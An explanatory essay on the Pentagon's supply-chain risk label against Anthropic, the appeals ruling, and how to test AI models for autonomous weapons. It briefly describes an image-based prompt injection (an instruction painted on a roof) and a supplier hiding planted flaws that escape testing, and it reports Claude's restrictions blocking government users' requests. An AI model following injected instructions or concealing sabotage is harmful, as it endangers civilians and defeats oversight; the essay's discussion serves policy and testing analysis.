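The appeals court disagreed about the risk. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that it was up to the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks.

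The label under the 2018 law therefore still stands and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. When the courts first split in April, MeriTalk explained that Anthropic could still work with other agencies and that contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

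On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20 and seems not to have done so by early December.

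### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. His January order covered every AI contract, so companies that signed afterwards presumably accepted "any lawful use", though they may have negotiated other terms.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic's talks collapsed. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His verdict is weak evidence against the layer, because he was writing about a rival that had just won the work and the district court's order doesn't describe the layer.

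A technical safeguard could in principle work better than Anthropic's restriction, because Anthropic had no way to enforce the restriction and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. But a safeguard that the Pentagon could switch off would offer little more protection than the restriction did.

A company that accepts a broad contract also doesn't have to help with every lawful project. In the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, OpenAI's model was only meant to translate spoken commands, and Google withdrew after an ethics review.

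### An objection that can expire

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for his two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and making the surveillance more accurate would only make it worse. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons is that the models make too many mistakes, so it would no longer apply if they stopped making them. Someone who believes a machine should never decide to kill a person would object even to one that never made a mistake.

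However, Anthropic's position may be only partly technical. The company also argued that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and in a January essay on AI risks, including autonomous weapons, Amodei called for "bright red lines". Even under the terms of his February statement, better models would not be enough, because the guardrails would also have to exist.

The larger problem is that the statement doesn't define "reliable enough". Without a number, Anthropic could raise the standard each time a model improved, and the Pentagon could declare that a model had met it whenever it wanted the weapon.

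A usable standard would have to name a task and an operational domain, such as picking out military trucks on rural roads in daylight. It would also set an error limit before testing began. Showing that the model meets a limit of one wrongly selected civilian vehicle in 1,000, for example, would require testing it on about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. Running the same scene ten times would show whether the model is consistent, but it would not count as ten vehicles, because the runs are not independent.

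Soldiers should judge the same images as the model, under the same time limits. If they wrongly select one vehicle in 200, a model that meets the limit might protect civilians better than they do. If they make fewer mistakes than the model, its speed would have to justify the extra deaths.

Some testers should also try to fool the model. Frontier models can read text in images, so an enemy might paint an instruction on a roof and get the model to follow it, a trick that wouldn't work on a simple tracker. Other tests should check whether the model calls off an attack when civilians appear beside the target.

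A pass would apply only to the model tested. According to the district court's order, engineers can't update a Claude model the way they update ordinary software. They train a new model and replace the old one completely, so the 3,000 vehicles would have to be tested again. The old result remains useful as long as the military keeps the old model, which doesn't change once installed.

No frontier model is publicly known to have passed such a test. The nearest evidence comes from office work, where one agent completed only about 36 percent of its tasks on all ten attempts. That agent used an older model, and navigating menus is very different from identifying trucks. Still, Amodei's claim was plausible in February and remains so in December. His statement contains no test results, so outsiders can't check the claim.

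### Who should decide that a model is ready?

Each possible judge has a different weakness:

| Judge | What it knows | What it lacks | Its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | How it trained the model, and where its own tests found failures | The military's targets, prompts and results | Sales, and a reputation for caution |
| The military user | Real missions, sensors and enemies | Full knowledge of the training | Getting the weapon into service |
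| A court | What the two sides put on record | Any means of testing a model | None in the sale |
| An independent tester | Whatever the maker and the military disclose | Authority, unless a law provides it | None, if its income doesn't depend on the result |

Anthropic's warning deserves some weight because it was costly. The company had an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, and it told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company is more believable when it says its own product isn't ready than when it says it is. But a company's caution can also be advertising, and Anthropic can't see how its models perform on military systems.

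The Pentagon and its cloud providers already do some of this work. They test each new Claude model before use by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

The government argued in court that AI models are so opaque that a supplier could hide a harmful change in a new model. Two of the three appeals judges shared the concern at a hearing in May. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," said Judge Gregory Katsas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

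Both sides therefore cited unpredictability, Anthropic as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons and the government as a reason to keep it out of the Pentagon altogether. The government also conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so any distrust based on opacity should apply equally to the models replacing Claude.

A saboteur would design a flaw to escape testing, so the Pentagon could believe without contradiction that its tests catch common mistakes but not planted ones. But rare mistakes can also escape testing, even when no one has hidden them.

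Neither court ruled on whether Claude could safely run a weapon, and judges are poorly placed to do so. They can assess whether officials followed the law and gave their real reasons. Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts must separate genuine security judgements from pretexts. That would make officials more honest about their reasons, but it would not measure how often a model misidentifies targets.

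An independent tester with security clearance seems the best choice, provided the maker discloses known failures and the military supplies realistic scenes. The tester would need the power to delay a weapon, or the military could ignore its findings. The FAA has roughly this role for airliners.

Congress would probably have to create such a body. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks for safeguards in the 2027 defence bill. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want legislators to question officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Questions are a weaker remedy than a test, but Congress can ask them without passing a law.

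### Do existing tests already cover the risk?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and senior approval for most of them. If officials follow it, an unreliable AI model should fail testing long before it reaches a battlefield.

But the directive sets no maximum error rate, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A supplier with an "any lawful use" contract would have no say in the changes. Anthropic's restriction would have mattered most if the Pentagon weakened its rules. This helps explain why both sides cared so much about the weapon, even though neither said it wanted to build one.

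### Should a supplier set military policy?

A harder objection to answer is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. MeriTalk reports that after the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

Michael told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to the two restrictions. If his account is right, the arrangement would have been unworkable in an emergency, because a crew with one minute to stop a missile would not have time to call Anthropic.

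Stating a product's limits is different from making military policy, though. If a manufacturer rates a helicopter to lift four tonnes, a commander who overloads it in an emergency answers for the result. Anthropic went further by forbidding the use in its contract instead of warning against it. But companies can normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose they consider unsafe. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it change suppliers.

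The objection gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it is irrelevant to how often a model picks the wrong truck, which doesn't depend on who has the authority to use the model. A restriction that ended once a model passed an agreed test would also answer much of the objection, because the supplier could not keep it in place indefinitely.

### What if rivals don't wait?

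Russia has probably already used drones that choose their own targets, and Amodei concedes that fully autonomous weapons may become critical. An army that waits for excellent test results before deploying such weapons could lose to an enemy that deploys them after mediocre ones.

A rival's progress can change how much risk is worth taking, but it doesn't make a model more reliable. A country facing defeat might reasonably accept a weapon it would reject in peacetime. It would still need to know the weapon's error rate, because a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicles can also attack friendly ones, as Patriot missiles attacked friendly aircraft in 2003.

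The argument also doesn't show that the weapon needs a frontier model. Ships already use fixed rules to shoot down missiles, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia used a small onboard computer. Where a frontier model would offer an advantage, such as in coordinating hundreds of drones, fear of rivals is a strong reason to pay for the research and testing that Anthropic offered to share.

Competition between suppliers also weakens Anthropic's position. If the Pentagon installs another company's model instead, Anthropic's refusal protects civilians only if that model is more reliable or the Pentagon uses it more cautiously. A testing requirement for every supplier would avoid this problem.
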